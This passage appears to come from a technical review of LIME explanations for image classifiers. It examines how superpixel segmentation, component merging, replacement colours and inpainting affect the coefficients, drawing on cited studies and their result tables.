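where the sum runs over the pixels in the component, x_u is the pixel's value and x̄_u its replacement. To see why, put the rule for altered images, z_j x_u + (1 − z_j) x̄_u, into the weighted sum. The output becomes a constant plus, for each component, z_j times the expression above. It is already a weighted sum of the mask, so the surrogate can match it perfectly. The bandwidth no longer matters, and the coefficients add up to the difference between the output for the original image and the output for the image with everything off.

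The coefficient measures how much a component contributes to the prediction, rather than how sensitive the prediction is to changes in that component. In one test on a handwritten digit, the model had its largest weights in the lower right corner, but the superpixel there had a coefficient of zero because its pixels were all black and so was the replacement. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) make the same point about LIME on numerical data in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They explained 100 predictions of a linear regression for life expectancy, using World Health Organization data. LIME returned the model's weights multiplied by the inputs, whereas methods that add small random changes to the inputs returned the weights themselves.

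### Merging components

When the black box is linear, the division into components only determines which pixel contributions LIME adds together. Each pixel's contribution doesn't depend on the component boundaries, as long as the replacement stays the same.

The division into components can change which component ranks first. Suppose that three components contribute 3, 3 and 4 to a prediction, so the third ranks first. If the segmenter merges the first two, the new component has a coefficient of 6 and ranks first instead, although the black box, the image and the total of 10 have not changed. Sorting components by their coefficients therefore favours large ones, other things being equal, and the background may rank higher if the segmenter draws it as one big region and the object as many small ones.

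Merging components can also hide their effects. If one component contributes +3 and its neighbour −3, the merged component has a coefficient of 0 and looks irrelevant, even though each half strongly affects the black box's output. Every superpixel already merges many pixels, so a zero coefficient does not prove that a region has no effect on the output.

It might seem that such simple addition works only for linear black boxes. In fact, with fair coins and a fixed replacement colour, it holds for any black box when two components merge. Let f₁₁ be the average output with both components on, f₁₀ the average with only the first on, f₀₁ with only the second on, and f₀₀ with both off. The two separate coefficients are

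$$\beta_1 = \tfrac12 (f_{11} - f_{01}) + \tfrac12 (f_{10} - f_{00}), \qquad \beta_2 = \tfrac12 (f_{11} - f_{10}) + \tfrac12 (f_{01} - f_{00})$$

Adding the two coefficients cancels the terms with only one component on and leaves f₁₁ − f₀₀, which equals the coefficient of the merged component. That coefficient doesn't depend on the model's outputs when only one of the two parts is visible, where the parts might have behaved quite differently.

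With a nonlinear black box, unlike a linear one, merging two components can change the coefficients of the others. In the example of the shape that spans three superpixels, each superpixel has a coefficient of 0.25. If two of them are merged, the merged component gets 0.5, the sum of their coefficients, but the third superpixel's coefficient also rises to 0.5, although that superpixel has not changed. While the first two were separate, both were on in only a quarter of the masks. Once merged, they are on in half of them, so the third completes the shape twice as often. This happens only if the third component's influence depends on the other two jointly, in a way that does not split into one effect for each. Neural networks probably have this kind of dependence at least sometimes.

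Merging two components removes all the images in which one is visible and the other is not, so the surrogate no longer has to match the black box on them. Han and colleagues prove that any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is badly wrong in some other neighbourhood, unless the black box is as simple as the surrogate. Dividing a picture differently is one way to choose another neighbourhood, so two divisions can give different sets of coefficients, each the best fit to its own images.

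### The link to integrated gradients

Real image classifiers are neither linear nor simple detectors. Garreau and Mardaoui asked how well the linear formula would still predict LIME's explanations with suitable weights in place of w_u. They took the weights from integrated gradients, a 2017 method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan that gives each pixel its own score.

The gradient at a pixel is the slope of the model's output when that pixel changes slightly. A single slope at the original image is a poor guide to larger changes, and when a network is very confident its slopes can be close to zero everywhere. Integrated gradients instead considers a series of images that fade from the replacement x̄ to the original x. It averages the slope along this path and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

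$$\text{score}_u = (x_u - \bar{x}_u) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\bigl(\bar{x} + t\,(x - \bar{x})\bigr)\,dt$$

For a linear model the slope is always w_u, so adding up the scores within a superpixel gives exactly LIME's coefficient. For other models the sum approximates the coefficient. To test this approximation, Garreau and Mardaoui computed the path average from 20 images and compared the superpixels that ranked highest under each method. They measured overlap by dividing the number of superpixels in both lists by the number in either. They used 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-category collection, and 1,000 larger photographs from the 2017 ImageNet challenge.

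| Network | Images | Overlap, top five | Overlap, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Two random choices of five superpixels out of 60 would score about 0.05. A score of 0.35 corresponds to between two and three shared superpixels out of five, so the link exists even for InceptionV3, but it is far too weak to replace running LIME. The coefficient values also differed considerably, even where the lists agreed.

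The fall from 0.99 to 0.71 on the same kind of image suggests that a linear description fits deeper networks less well. The further drop to 0.35 is harder to interpret because both the photographs and the networks changed. Sampling noise may also explain part of it.

Han and colleagues found a similar closeness in tabular data. For a network with three hidden layers that predicted life expectancy, LIME and integrated gradients gave similar explanations, while plain gradients gave different ones. Each column was a separate component, so the result supports the link between the methods but doesn't test any grouping of columns.

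If the link holds for a given model, a user can examine the division with little computation. With a single replacement colour, the pixel scores do not depend on the superpixels, so she could compute them once, from 20 gradient evaluations instead of 1,000 queries per LIME run, and add them up under as many divisions as she likes. This shortcut fails with the default mean colour, because the replacement image changes with every new set of superpixels. It also requires access to the model's gradients, which a black box does not provide, and a model whose output changes smoothly. A random forest's output moves in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and every pixel would score zero, even where LIME's coefficients are large.

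## How much does the choice of image segmentation change an explanation?

On real photographs, changing the segmentation can visibly change the explanation. HLRS's blog post *A study in LIME* shows this with a photograph of a lime, which the InceptionV3 network labels "lemon" with probability 0.7. LIME highlights quite different parts of the picture depending on which algorithm divides it into superpixels.

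Comparing segmenters on one photograph can't show why their explanations differ, because replacing one segmenter with another usually changes three things at once: where the borders fall, how many regions there are, and how large each region is relative to the others. Any of these can change LIME's coefficients, even for a simple shape detector. Most published comparisons varied more than one of them.

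### How the common segmenters form regions

Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour. It estimates the density at each pixel, which is high when many pixels of similar colour lie nearby. Then it links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density and cuts all links longer than a maximum distance. Each group of pixels that are still connected forms one superpixel. The user sets the maximum distance and the kernel size (the scale on which the algorithm measures density), but cannot set the number of superpixels.

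Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, worked out how these settings affect the number of superpixels. Doubling either one leaves roughly a quarter as many. Flat areas are a particular problem because random variation between pixels creates many small density peaks, each of which becomes a superpixel. In one photograph, a nearly uniform rectangle contains 56 superpixels under the default settings of the Python library scikit-image. The number in flat areas also grows in proportion to the area in pixels, so a copy of the photograph with twice the width and height should have about four times as many there. Resizing a picture can therefore change its explanation. *LIMEcraft* (2021) warns that automatic segmentation also makes LIME sensitive to slight noise in the image.

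With SLIC, the user asks for a number of regions, k. The algorithm places k centres on a regular grid, assigns each pixel to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. "Closest" combines colour and position:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2}$$

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s the distance in pixels, and S the spacing of the original grid. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and 49 centres, S is 32 pixels. The compactness m determines how much position counts, so the regions are nearly square when m is high, and their borders follow changes of colour more closely when it is low.

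Felzenszwalb's method starts with single pixels and joins neighbouring regions when the difference across their border is small compared with the variation inside them. Its "scale" setting affects region size only indirectly, and one region may cover most of a picture while others have a few pixels. Watershed treats edge strength as height in a landscape and floods the landscape from chosen starting points, so regions meet along strong edges. The compact version also penalises distance from the starting point, which makes the regions more even in size.

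The number and sizes of regions depend largely on the image in Quickshift and Felzenszwalb's method, while SLIC and compact watershed give the user much more control over both. Without carefully matched settings, a comparison between the two groups also compares different numbers and sizes of regions.

### The malaria comparison

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network, to recognise malaria-infected cells in microscope images. It classified 96.4% of test images correctly. They then took 85 correctly classified images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection, and marked the sign by hand. For each segmenter, they compared the marked area with the superpixel that had the highest LIME coefficient. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which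 is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Segmenter | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, as LIME uses it by default | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The default quickshift did much worse than every other method, but tuning it closed four fifths of the gap to the best one, so the settings mattered more than the algorithm. Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except the default quickshift to maximise the same overlap they reported, so the scores show what is possible when the correct answer is already known. The segments' borders, number and sizes all varied between the rows.

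The measure also depends heavily on the size of the superpixels. Suppose the parasite covers 100 pixels and lies inside a superpixel of 400. Even if LIME correctly ranks that superpixel first, the overlap is only 100/400, or 0.25. If the segmenter instead cuts the parasite into four equal pieces, the top-ranked piece alone scores 25/100, which is also 0.25. A high score requires a superpixel about as large as the parasite, whatever the network responds to.

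The top scores are surprisingly high, since automatic borders rarely match a hand-drawn outline to within 2%, let alone on 85 images. The calculation may have also counted pixels outside both regions as agreement. If the parasite and the chosen superpixel each covered 1% of the picture without overlapping, 98% of the pixels would still agree. The paper doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to settle this, but if those pixels were counted, a high score in the table mostly means that the regions were small.

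Schallner and colleagues expected the ranking to change for other images, and suggested that Felzenszwalb's method might do best where the relevant features are large and uneven. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) prefers quickshift to SLIC, because quickshift captured more of the target object in an example image. That is a judgement by eye, but it is a reason not to treat the malaria ranking as general.

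### Where the borders fall

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, came closest to varying the borders alone. They compared a 7 × 7 grid of squares, which ignores the picture's content, with SLIC started from 49 centres. Both methods gave about the same number of regions, though SLIC's varied more in size. They explained the predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three convolutional networks from 2015 or earlier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

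The study measured the quality of explanations with a deletion test, which gradually covers the photograph with its mean colour, once starting from the most important pixels and once from the least important. If the explanation is good, the predicted probability falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score is the difference between the two runs' average probabilities, in percentage points, so a random order would score about zero.

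The table gives the scores for LIME and three related methods. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by regression, while PDA and RISE average the outputs with a region hidden or visible. "Smoothed" means pixels near a border receive a blend of the neighbouring regions' scores.

| Regions | LIME | Kernel SHAP | PDA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 15.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Grid, smoothed | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
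| SLIC | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smoothed | 18.2 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 18.8 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised LIME's score by 2.4 points, whereas the choice among these four methods changed the score by at most 1.3 points within any row. Smoothing the grid added 1.8 points without moving any borders, so part of the grid's disadvantage probably comes from the abrupt jumps in importance that it puts in arbitrary places.

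Sampling mattered far more than segmentation or smoothing. Using random masks, LIME scored 6.8 with 50 samples, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. The table averages scores over good and bad sampling schemes, so the gain from better borders in a well-sampled run could be larger or smaller than 2.4 points.

### How many regions there are

LIME scored very low with 50 samples largely because of the number of regions. With 49 regions, the surrogate has 50 unknowns (one coefficient per region and a constant). Least squares can then fit 50 samples almost perfectly whatever the outputs are, so the coefficients are mostly noise. RISE, which fits no regression, scored 16.0 with the same number of samples. A segmenter that returns more regions also raises the number of samples LIME needs.

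In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) varied the number of regions more directly. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. Besides quickshift and SLIC, they used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. In one series of tests, they kept these boxes fixed and divided the rest of the page with finer and finer grids.

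The table shows three of their measures. Consistency is the rank correlation between repeated LIME runs on the same regions, where 1 means the same order every time. Deletion is the model's average confidence as the regions turn black one by one, starting with the most important, so lower is better. Insertion starts from the fully black image and restores the regions in the same order, so higher is better. The last column is insertion minus deletion, a score similar to Pihlgren and Främling's, because restoring the most important regions first produces the same images as blacking out the least important first.

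| Regions | Consistency | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Text boxes, rest of page undivided | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
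| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Consistency fell steadily from 0.88 to 0.62 as the number of regions rose, although the text boxes stayed the same. The plain 4 × 4 grid was the most consistent division even though it cuts through the text, so having only 16 regions seems to be enough to make explanations stable. Telnoff and colleagues, however, attribute stable explanations partly to regions that match a document's structure.

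Consistency rose with more samples, so low values are a sign of sampling noise, not component bias. The score also depends on the order of all regions, including blank ones. If 200 patches of blank paper have coefficients near zero, their order will be nearly random, which lowers the score even if the top five regions never change.

Dividing an image very finely can also leave the explanation practically blank. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2019) applied LIME to two convolutional networks that detect tumours in tissue images 96 pixels wide and high. One test used only grids of equal squares, from 9 to 576 per image. In the finest grid, each square was 4 pixels wide, and the map of coefficients was practically blank because no single square held enough tissue to affect the prediction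 noticeably.

Coarse grids favour diffuse evidence, while fine grids can locate small details but are noisier. A user who does not know whether a model relies on a small detail or a broad texture may therefore have to try several grids. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which analyses brain scans with a method other than LIME, recommends both coarse and fine divisions for this reason.

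### How large each region is relative to the others

The tumour study also isolates the effect of relative superpixel size fairly well. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues tuned SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method to produce the same number of superpixels as quickshift on each image, usually between 20 and 40, but the superpixels' borders and relative sizes still varied. On some images of uniform tumour tissue, Felzenszwalb's method put nearly everything into one giant superpixel, which often received a coefficient above 0.95. On the same images, quickshift and SLIC produced superpixels that all received low coefficients.

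This difference comes from component bias, not sampling noise, since repeated runs with 10,000 samples per explanation typically differed by 0.001 or less. A pathologist would see one decisive area on the first map and almost nothing on the others, although the network and the tissue were the same. Any piece of the tumour was probably enough for the network to make its prediction, so when the tumour was divided into many small components, each received a low coefficient.

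On most images, the most important area was roughly the same with all three segmenters. But the researchers judged this by eye on about forty images, and published ten of them for comparison.

Large regions also make an explanation less specific. In *ExpLIMEable*, Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues built an interactive tool for comparing LIME explanations of a network that classifies brain tumours in MRI scans. Users can segment an image with quickshift, SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method or watershed, and change the number, size and borders of the segments. In their example, very large superpixels made most of the brain appear to support the tumour prediction, including tissue that looked healthy. They also suggest that LIME may be more robust when one superpixel contains the whole tumour than when several divide it. This impression is tentative because the tool has only six prepared images and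 no numerical measure, but it fits the calculation for a shape that spans several components.

Dividing a region's LIME score by its area to correct for size makes sense if each pixel contributes separately, as in a linear model. But if the network needs the whole region to recognise anything, importance per pixel has no clear meaning. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* recommends something similar to dividing by area when regions differ widely in size.

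### Agreement with people and effect on the model

A deletion test and overlap with a human marking measure different properties of an explanation. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) calls these faithfulness and localisation and measures them separately. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) draws the same distinction: an explanation may closely match the target a user has chosen without showing what matters to the model.

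For example, suppose a parasite covers 100 pixels but the network responds only to a dark spot of 30 pixels inside it. One segmenter makes the whole parasite a superpixel, and another makes the spot its own superpixel. If LIME ranks these superpixels first, the overlap with a human outline of the parasite is 1 for the first segmenter and 0.3 for the second. The second does better in a deletion test that covers a few pixels at a time, because covering its 30 pixels removes all the evidence, while the first may need up to 100.

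Something similar may have happened with the tumour images, where LIME often highlighted areas smaller than the tumour that medical annotators had outlined. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues concluded that the networks needed less of the tissue than a pathologist does. That is plausible, but superpixels smaller than the tumour could produce the same pattern, and they did not use a deletion test to check which explanation was right.

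The problem is more serious for the scanned documents. Many pages carry identification codes that differ by document type, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which covering the codes substantially reduced the accuracy of several models. A person asked to mark what makes a page an invoice is unlikely to choose the code, so an explanation that reveals this shortcut gets a poor overlap score, even though someone checking the model needs to see it.

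In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. This is good evidence that the choice of regions can hide a shortcut. The comparison doesn't show how often SLIC finds codes that the text boxes miss, because it included only pages on which the text boxes had succeeded.

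Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC hides the code by merging it with the surrounding background. Merging would hide the code only if the background pushed the prediction the other way. It seems at least as likely that the code is hidden because SLIC splits it between several superpixels, or because of sampling noise among many regions.

Deletion tests can mislead too. Quickshift's low deletion score of 0.07 on the documents is slightly better than SLIC's, but its insertion score is the worst in the table. The difference of 0.01 means its ranking was hardly better than a random order. The network probably lost confidence as soon as black covered any part of the page. A low deletion score is therefore weak evidence unless covering the least important regions first gives a clearly different result.

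The deletion test scores of different divisions are also not strictly comparable, because each step covers one region, whatever its size. When the rest of the page was a single region, one step covered the whole background. This division gave the best-fitting surrogate, but its negative difference means that covering the regions in reverse order would have scored better. With text boxes only, the background was not a component and presumably stayed visible, which may account for some of that division's large advantage. Pihlgren and Främling avoid unequal steps by covering the same share of pixels each time. They caution that nobody knows whether such scores reflect how useful an explanation is to people.

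None of these comparisons measured both overlap and deletion on the same explanations, so we can't tell from them how often the two measures disagree. SLIC beat the default quickshift on overlap in the malaria images, and it beat the grid on deletion in the ImageNet photographs.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

All the networks in these comparisons were convolutional. Vision transformers first cut the image into fixed square patches, which form a 14 × 14 grid in ViT-B/16. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes patches as natural units for explaining such models but notes that their borders follow a grid, not the shapes in the image. Superpixel borders, however, cut through patches, so switching off one superpixel leaves many patches partly altered. Which problem is worse for LIME is an open question.

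*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) uses whole objects as the units of explanation for vision-language models, which produce text about an image. It reports better results than other attribution methods, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of segmentation. The 2.4 points that LIME gained from SLIC on older networks may not be a reliable estimate of the gain on either kind of model. A user can repeat that test on a newer model by comparing a grid with SLIC at the same number of regions, using a few hundred queries per image.

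## What does it mean to switch a component off?

In a photograph, switching a component off means painting over it. A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels and cannot skip any of them, so LIME has to put other pixels in the gap. (Most text classifiers accept inputs of varying length, which is why LIME can delete words outright.)

A region's coefficient therefore measures the difference between the region's content and its replacement, as the formula for linear black boxes showed. In a photograph of a black cat on a white sofa, painting regions black leaves most of the cat unchanged, so a user who chose black could conclude that the network relies on the sofa. White paint leaves most of the sofa unchanged, and a user who chose it could conclude that the network relies on the cat.

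Each of the usual replacements rests on an assumption about the model.

| Replacement | What the region becomes | What the user assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour (LIME's default) | A flat patch in the region's own average colour | The model uses detail inside regions, not their average colour or outline |
| One fixed colour | The same black, grey or white everywhere | That colour is not evidence for or against any class |
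| Random colour | A flat patch in a randomly drawn colour | The effects of individual colours cancel out over many samples |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | The model uses fine detail, not coarse shapes |
| Generated filling | Content that another model predicts from the surroundings | The filling is plausible and does not put the evidence back |

No colour is neutral for every class. Blue, for instance, may count as evidence for sky or water. Drawing a new colour for every sample avoids relying on a single colour, but the same mask then produces different images and outputs, which adds to the sampling noise.

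### Why mean colour hides so little

Mean colour barely changes a region that is already nearly uniform, such as a clear sky or an out-of-focus background. Suppose that brightness rises steadily by g per pixel across a region w pixels wide. Painting the region in its mean then changes its pixels by an average squared amount of about

$$\frac{g^2 w^2}{12}$$

Switching a region off by replacing it with its mean has less effect when the segmentation is finer. A region half as wide changes only a quarter as much, and a region of one pixel doesn't change because it already equals its mean.

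Outlines also remain visible when LIME fills regions with their mean colours. Segmenters such as quickshift tend to place borders where the colour changes, so neighbouring regions usually have different means. With every region off, the photograph becomes a mosaic that looks like a blurred copy of the original. In the extreme case, a model that used only the picture's average brightness would give the same output for every mask.

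Sokol and Flach apply this to the best-known LIME example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. The mean colour of a snowy region is off-white, so the altered picture still seems to show snow. They conclude that the published explanations are open to doubt. But using the mean colour should make snow look less important than it is, so it gives no reason to distrust an explanation that ranks snow highly. It does mean that a low coefficient for snow would be poor evidence that a classifier ignores it.

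### Sokol and Flach's test of replacement colours

In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020), Sokol and Flach measured how much of a picture's content survives each replacement. They resized 100 ImageNet photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and used SLIC to divide each one into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions. They covered progressively more regions, from none to all, using 20 random selections of regions at each step. The eight replacements were black, white, red, green, blue, pink, mean colour, and a random colour for each region. For every altered picture, they recorded the squared change in the probability that Inception v3 gave to its original top class. The 2024 journal version repeats the test with 11 replacements and 100 random selections per step.

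Mean colour changed the probability less than any other replacement, and the gap widened steadily from 5 regions to 40, consistent with the formula above. The other colours all had similar effects. Giving each region its own random colour, which keeps the borders visible, had a negligibly smaller effect than using a single colour.

One photograph shows how large the differences can be. Inception v3 labels it "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%. Sokol and Flach divided it into 11 regions and covered all but one of them.

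| Replacement for the other ten regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 84% | 0 |
| Mean colour | 78% | 0.004 |
| A random colour for each region | 56% | 0.08 |
| Black | 15% | 0.48 |

(The 2020 version gives 83% for the original, 77% for mean colour and 9% for black.)

They recommend against mean colour on the basis of this test, which is good evidence that mean colour leaves a lot of information in place. The test does not show that black removes information cleanly, however. Any large change in the output gives a large squared change, whether the network has lost the evidence or is reacting to the black paint. For the blackened dog photograph, for example, *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) lists "Siberian husky" as the network's top class, at 59%. The one visible region still led the network to a very similar breed, so a good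 part of the fall in "Eskimo dog" came from a switch between two near-identical classes.

*LIMEtree* also reports the coefficients for this photograph. The two most important regions scored 0.409 and 0.326 with mean colour, but 0.299 and 0.332 with black, so their order reversed. Sokol and Flach used the same masks in both runs, so the reversal came from the replacement, not a new random draw. The choice of replacement therefore contributes to component bias, as the borders do.

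The choice among fixed colours can still matter when the curves are close together, because the curves average over many photographs and masks, while an explanation depends on which regions of a single photograph change the output. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight different colours and compared the most important regions for every pair. The overlap was barely higher than between random explanations. The regions were patches of 16 × 16 pixels, nearly 200 per picture, so some of the disagreement may be noise from estimating so many coefficients. Even so, a user who has tried only one colour has little reason to trust the ranking. Running the same masks with black, grey and white is a quick way to check whether it depends on the colour.

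Choosing the colour in a more sophisticated way does not seem to solve the problem. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules for choosing the colour on a photograph of a plaster, including the mean of the whole image, the mean of the neighbouring regions and the median along the image border. None of the eight explanations ranked the plaster first. They chose the photograph because default LIME had failed on it, so the result shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

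Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested more directly whether a replacement removes an object. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and counted how often Inception v3 still classified the species correctly.

| Filling | Correct species |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
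| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur is clearly the weakest at hiding what a picture shows. On a separate set of 2,000 photographs, blurring the whole picture still left an average probability of 0.32 for the correct class. The other replacements are harder to rank by their scores. When grey replaces a heron, the network may still recognise the bird from the outline of the grey area, but it may also guess correctly from the surrounding marsh, which doesn't show that the grey failed to hide the heron. Noise has the lowest score but also produces the least natural pictures, so the score alone can't identify the best replacement.

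### Pictures unlike anything in the training data

A replacement that removes the evidence can still distort the explanation, because the altered picture may be unlike anything the network was trained on. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a network labels a photograph "freight car" with probability 0.832. When they painted grey over random regions of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. The grey shapes themselves probably caused the fall, but LIME would attribute it to the loss of the background and so rate the background as very important.

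Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They painted black patches over 10,000 ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These errors are systematic, since a photograph covered in black squares looks something like a crossword. The network's prediction often changed even when they covered the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original subject.

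Default image LIME covers about half of the picture in almost every sample, which can skew the labels the classifier gives. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 of LIME's samples, 500 for each of 200 photographs, with grey as the replacement. About 20.5% of them were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom), compared with the 0.3% expected for three classes if labels were spread evenly across ImageNet's 1,000. When most samples get a probability near zero for the class being explained, whichever regions are visible, LIME has almost no variation to fit, and its ranking of the regions depends heavily on the few samples that score higher.

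Deletion tests have the same problem, because they also work by covering regions. Jain and colleagues blackened regions of ResNet-50's input images in the order given by its own LIME explanation, in the orders given by explanations of two other networks, and in random order. All four orders changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a meaningless one. One possible control is to cover the same number of randomly chosen regions and compare the effects. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses this control in an audit of image classifiers. Covering the regions its method marked as task-relevant usually reduced accuracy more than covering random ones, but with a finer grid, random masking sometimes reduced it more. The paper treats this as a possible sign of unfamiliar inputs.

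LIME is arguably doing its job here, because the network really does respond to half-covered pictures in this way, and that is useful to someone who wants to know how a camera system copes with dirt on the lens. But most users ask why the network gave its answer for an ordinary photograph. Its behaviour on black squares helps answer that only if it handles both kinds of picture similarly, and the drift towards crosswords suggests that it often doesn't. Sampling masks with only a few regions off would reduce the distortion, since the damage grows with the covered area, but it would also change which combinations of regions the explanation can pick up.

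### Filling the gap with generated content

An inpainting model predicts what might plausibly fill a hole in a picture. Agarwal and Nguyen used one called DeepFill in place of LIME's grey paint and named the result LIME-G. Their samples no longer clustered in the puzzle classes, and the explanations improved modestly. When they used the heatmaps to draw a box around the main object, the error rate fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. In a deletion test on ImageNet, the average remaining probability fell from 0.136 to 0.117, where lower is better. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues more generally that generated content keeps the altered pictures close to real ones and so gives more faithful explanations than plain masking.

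Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainting model, and compared all three versions on ImageNet photographs with Inception v3.

| | Mean colour | DeepFill | LaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Saliency score, best setting (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
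| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

The distance in the first row compares the network's internal features on real and altered pictures. By this measure, DeepFill's pictures were less realistic than flat patches of mean colour, so generated content is not necessarily realistic. LaMa's score is impressive, but the distance doesn't measure whether the hidden content is gone. The altered pictures came from the same photographs as the real ones, so an inpainting model that restored the hidden content would score close to zero.

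The saliency score is computed on the picture cropped to the regions that LIME marks as important, and is better when the crop is small and the network still classifies it confidently. LaMa scores 0.19 better than mean colour, but the scores for the middle half of the 100 test pictures span more than one point. Lindl and colleagues also tried four settings for each inpainting model, and the table shows the best one, so the gain is modest at most.

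The two studies disagree on stability. Agarwal and Nguyen found LIME-G more consistent between runs than LIME, while Lindl and colleagues found it much less consistent. The most likely reason is that they compared LIME-G with different versions of LIME. Filling switched-off components with grey pushes many outputs to nearly zero and makes the fit noisy, whereas filling them with mean colour changes the picture so little that the outputs stay informative. The studies also used different numbers of samples.

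### What the filling model assumes

An explanation that uses inpainting also depends on how the inpainting model tends to fill gaps. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) warn in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that generated replacements can introduce their own artefacts, and both inpainting studies contain examples.

In one of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, the mask covered three rose hips but left a thin rim visible. LaMa used the rim to redraw the rose hips, and the network's confidence stayed high. If LaMa redraws a region whenever LIME removes it, that region will get a coefficient near zero, however much the network relies on it. Extending the mask by eight pixels on every side removed the rose hips, but the extended masks overlap, so switching off one region also alters its neighbours.

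DeepFill made the opposite kind of mistake when Agarwal and Nguyen used it to fill in the background around a bird. It added feathers and beaks to the background. It had learned to complete a background where an object was missing, not to generate one from the object alone. LIME's random masks require both, often in the same image. An inpainting model may also be unfamiliar with the subject of the image. LaMa learned from photographs of places and celebrities' faces, which would not teach it how to fill a gap in an X-ray.

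Generated filling also changes the mathematics. With a fixed replacement, a linear black box is exactly a weighted sum of the mask. An inpainting model looks at the whole picture, so what it paints at pixel u depends on which other regions are off. If j(u) is the region that contains the pixel, a linear black box gives

$$\sum_u w_u \bigl( z_{j(u)}\, x_u + (1 - z_{j(u)})\, \bar{x}_u(z) \bigr)$$

Because the replacement x̄ now varies with the mask z, this is generally no longer a weighted sum of the zeros and ones. Even for the simplest black box, the surrogate makes errors, which become sampling noise. Lindl and colleagues suspect this dependence on the mask is one reason their explanations were less stable than plain LIME's. The dependence can also be useful. If an object spans two regions, the inpainting model can erase it when both are off, but may fill in the missing part when only one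 is.

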